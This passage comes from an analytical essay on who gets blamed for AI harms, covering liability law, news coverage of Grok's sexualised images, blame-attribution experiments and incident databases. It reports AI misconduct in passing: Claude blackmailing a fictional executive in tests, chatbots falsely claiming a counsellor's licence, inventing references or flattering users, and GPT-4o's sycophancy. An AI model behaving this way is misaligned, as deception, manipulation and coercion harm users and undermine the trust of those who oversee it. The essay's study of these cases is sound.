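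It also leaves open a version of the problem that Conway faced in *Garcia*. Under the introductory text, information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the printed paper. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker could argue that the advice was only information, and the injured user could reply that the software is meant to generate advice and did it badly. The user seems to have the better argument, because a chatbot's design, unlike the paper a column is printed on, helps determine what the advice is. A European court will have to decide whether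 that difference is enough to treat bad advice as a product defect.

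## Whom journalists, the public and incident databases blame

Courts can take years to decide who is to blame for a harmful output, but journalists usually have to describe it within hours, often before the company has explained anything. Their choice of who "said" or "did" something suggests to readers who was responsible. Some of those readers will later sit on juries, and the editors of incident databases work mostly from news reports.

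### "Grok says"

In the first days of January 2026, many news organisations reported that Grok had admitted making sexualised images of children, or had apologised for it. A Reuters story by Mishra and Sriram (2026), *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’*, treated the chatbot as a spokesperson, noting that "Grok gave no further details." xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian broadcaster CTV, which republished the story, asked xAI whether a person or the AI had written Grok's statement, and received the same reply.

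Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) traced Grok's apology to a user who had asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The resulting text expressed deep regret and called the episode "a failure in safeguards". In response to another request, for "a defiant non-apology", Grok called the image "just pixels" and told critics to "maybe log off". Anyone who treats the first post as xAI's position would have to treat the second the same way.

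Some outlets went further than Reuters. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* called one of Grok's replies an "admission" and reported that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) began by saying that Grok "is searching for solutions". The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* treated the chatbot's reply as an admission by the company.

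Other outlets were more careful. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) opened with the images and the French government's reaction, without quoting the chatbot. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explained that a user had requested the apology, but still said Grok had "admitted" generating the images.

The company's actual position, which X's safety team stated on 3 January, was nearly the opposite of the apology. It blamed the people making the requests. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) described the statement as "offering no apology for Grok's functionality". According to Grok's reply the day before, "we" were "urgently fixing" the safeguards. But on 6 January Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes,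 according to a WIRED count that Techdirt quotes. X didn't restrict the feature until two days later.

The Present Age's newsletter article *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* calls such coverage "a gift to tech companies", because the chatbot takes the blame while executives escape scrutiny. It suggests that xAI's refusal to answer should have been the headline. According to Literary Hub's *Stop anthropomorphizing lines of code*, the writer Ketan Joshi collected more examples and made a similar argument.

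They are right that the reports misled readers about who had spoken, and Reuters later changed its headline. But the reports may not have protected xAI, because a reader who learns that safeguards failed may well blame whoever runs them.

### A finding or an excuse?

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail to internet text about evil AI, and journalists disagreed about what kind of statement this was.

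The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) treated Anthropic's explanation mainly as a finding. The article called the research "a useful piece of detective work" and the explanation plausible, but doubted that it was complete. It also said that Claude had blackmailed the fictional executive "because we wrote the script", and that the script was in the training data "because we put it there". This is the data version of the mirror defence, made on Anthropic's behalf, much as some Twitter users had defended Microsoft over Tay. Although people in general wrote the stories, it was Anthropic that put them in Claude's training data.

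Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) used the word "blames" in its headline, but its opening paragraphs were more neutral and described the company's attempts to correct the behaviour. Someone who saw only the headline could easily think Anthropic had denied responsibility.

Vermes was the most critical of the three, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, which Futurism published under the label "Blame Game". According to the subheading, Anthropic "would rather blame the internet than its poor training". Vermes also quoted the next part of Anthropic's post, where the company said that its post-training had neither worsened nor improved the behaviour. That is a partial admission, though Anthropic admitted more in its research, which found that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. The criticism is a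 reasonable response to the post, but the article doesn't mention the research.

These examples can't show how common each kind of report was, and studies of AI news seem to have measured other things. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes earlier research that sorted coverage by tone or into topics such as "AI & Healthcare". *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how outlets in different countries and with different politics cover the risks of AI. Neither approach would distinguish between the articles about Claude, which covered the same topic and risk but differed over whether Anthropic was explaining itself or making excuses.

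### When people blame the machine

The evidence about the public is better. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in Britain and the United States a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts for money. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

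| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

When the user asks for the harm, people mostly accept the request version of the mirror defence. Someone who asked Grok to undress a stranger is in roughly this situation. When the user asks for something harmless, people mostly blame the AI. The user's score stays near 50 even when the AI also chooses the goal, which seems harsh on someone who never asked for money.

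This experiment didn't include a company that participants could blame. In a later one, Carro and Lagnado added the developer, and people judged it to be a major cause of the harm. They then saw the user as less of a cause than before, but their view of the AI's role didn't change in the same way. So people can hold a company responsible without excusing its product or fully excusing the user.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public desire to punish AI, lists as an open question whether blaming an AI reduces the blame on its developers. The answer depends partly on how researchers ask. If participants rate each party on a separate scale, they can give every party a high score. A jury dividing fault must make the shares add up to 100%, and it can't assign any to the AI, which isn't a legal person.

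Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to that share. They gave 199 American mock jurors two of four cases each, including a weight-loss plan and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. They then learned that the AI couldn't bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

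At first, 36% of the mock jurors put some of the fault on the AI. When these jurors had to reassign that fault, they often gave some of it to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the deployer. This happened in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated the shift.

In a hypothetical case, a victim has lost $100,000, and a juror assigns 40% of the fault to the deployer, 30% to the AI, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If the AI's 30% all goes to the deployer, the victim's share stays at 10% and the victim can recover $90,000. If the juror instead divides the 30% among the other three in proportion to their shares, the victim's share rises to about 14% and the award falls to about $86,000, even though the victim's conduct is the same.

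Nguyen and colleagues suggest a legal exception that would let the victim collect the whole award from anyone who carelessly deployed or used the AI. This would help if the blame had shifted to a user with no money, but not much if it had shifted to the victim, because the victim's own share of the blame would still be deducted from the award.

The mock jurors read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. Still, the result matters for laws like California's AB 316, which stops a company from arguing that its AI acted on its own, because jurors may think so anyway.

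### A fake counsellor and a false reference

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people about manipulative chatbot answers and asked them who was responsible. The participants discussed 11 scenarios, and their views on responsibility varied a great deal.

In a scenario where a chatbot pretended to be a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user, while 2 blamed nobody. In another, where a chatbot supported its answer with made-up academic references, 13 people blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. When a chatbot flattered someone about their IQ, 6 people blamed the user, and one participant said that users "just blindly trust" the model.

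People who noticed a manipulation and considered it deceptive often blamed the company's design decisions. Those who missed it or thought it normal more often blamed the model or the user. This may be why people reacted so differently to the two false claims to expertise. A company could have decided to make its chatbot claim a counsellor's licence, while an invented reference looks like a malfunction. But developers have known for years that models invent references, so a company could have foreseen both.

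If that pattern is general, a company gets less blame for manipulation that its users don't notice. Disclaimers may also reduce the blame. One participant thought that a warning about possible errors put the company in "a grey area".

The study is too small to settle this. All the participants were between 18 and 29, and many studied computing or design. The link between noticing deception and blaming the company comes from the researchers' reading of the interviews, not from a statistical test. The interviewer also explained the manipulation to anyone who hadn't seen it, which could have changed their answers about blame.

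### Does humanlike language move the blame?

Critics of the "Grok apologizes" headlines assumed that describing a chatbot as a person shifts blame away from its maker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of anthropomorphism, likewise warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording on 815 Americans. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions, one stating that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages of the edited articles, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer,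 and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

The wording made little or no difference to the rankings when Hou and colleagues analysed the two technologies together. For articles about language models alone, the evidence still pointed to no effect on the developer's ranking, but it was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

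Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check that one session of reading could change people's minds. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of users and developers barely changed. Opinions about responsibility may therefore be hard to shift in an hour by any means, which makes the main result less reassuring than it looks.

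The articles were also general explanations of the technology. None reported a chatbot confessing to something while its maker stayed silent, so the experiment doesn't show how the Grok headlines affected readers. The results do suggest that replacing "think" with "process" in ordinary articles won't do much to make companies accountable. Reporting accurately who made a statement seems more important.

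### What an incident database records

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harms and near misses involving AI, and lists a developer and a deployer for each incident where possible. The developer is whoever produced the system or part of it, and the deployer is whoever is responsible for it in real-world use. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. In almost 45%, the developer and deployer were the same. In 9.4%, neither was known, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

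The deployer category can cover a company that offers a chatbot or a criminal who uses one. Richards and colleagues give "unknown-hacker" as an example of an entry they had to reclassify. An editor recording Grok's sexualised images could list either X or the people who typed the requests as the deployer, which is the same choice Musk and his critics were arguing about.

The basic record also has no separate place for the training data, the system prompt, a missing safeguard or what the company knew beforehand. News reports rarely contain such details. Since 2023 the editors have tried to collect them by tagging companies' official responses, but when Richards and colleagues checked 163 tagged reports, they found only five that were official, voluntary responses. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, lawmakers and other people, or comments that journalists had obtained from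 companies. Those comments often blamed someone else. For instance, when a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust it.

The database can't show how often each party is at fault, because it depends on what English-language media cover and what volunteers submit. Summaries of the news can also introduce errors. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a different incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that describes all 3 million images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate as non-consensual. The Center hadn't determined whether anyone had consented.

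The MIT AI Risk Repository covers intent and timing. It is mainly a catalogue of risks drawn from other researchers' lists, not of incidents, and it classifies each risk by three questions:

- **Entity:** does a human or an AI cause it?
- **Intent:** is it an intended or an unintended result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does it arise before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" category for unclear cases. The answers help distinguish a scammer's deepfake (human, intentional, after deployment) from a chatbot's invented reference (AI, unintentional, after deployment). But they describe one cause at one moment, and most of the cases from Tay onwards had several causes. GPT-4o's flattery would probably count as an unintentional harm by an AI after deployment. OpenAI's employees, however, had chosen the reward signals and approved the launch before the general release, and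 those decisions would count as "human" and "before deployment".
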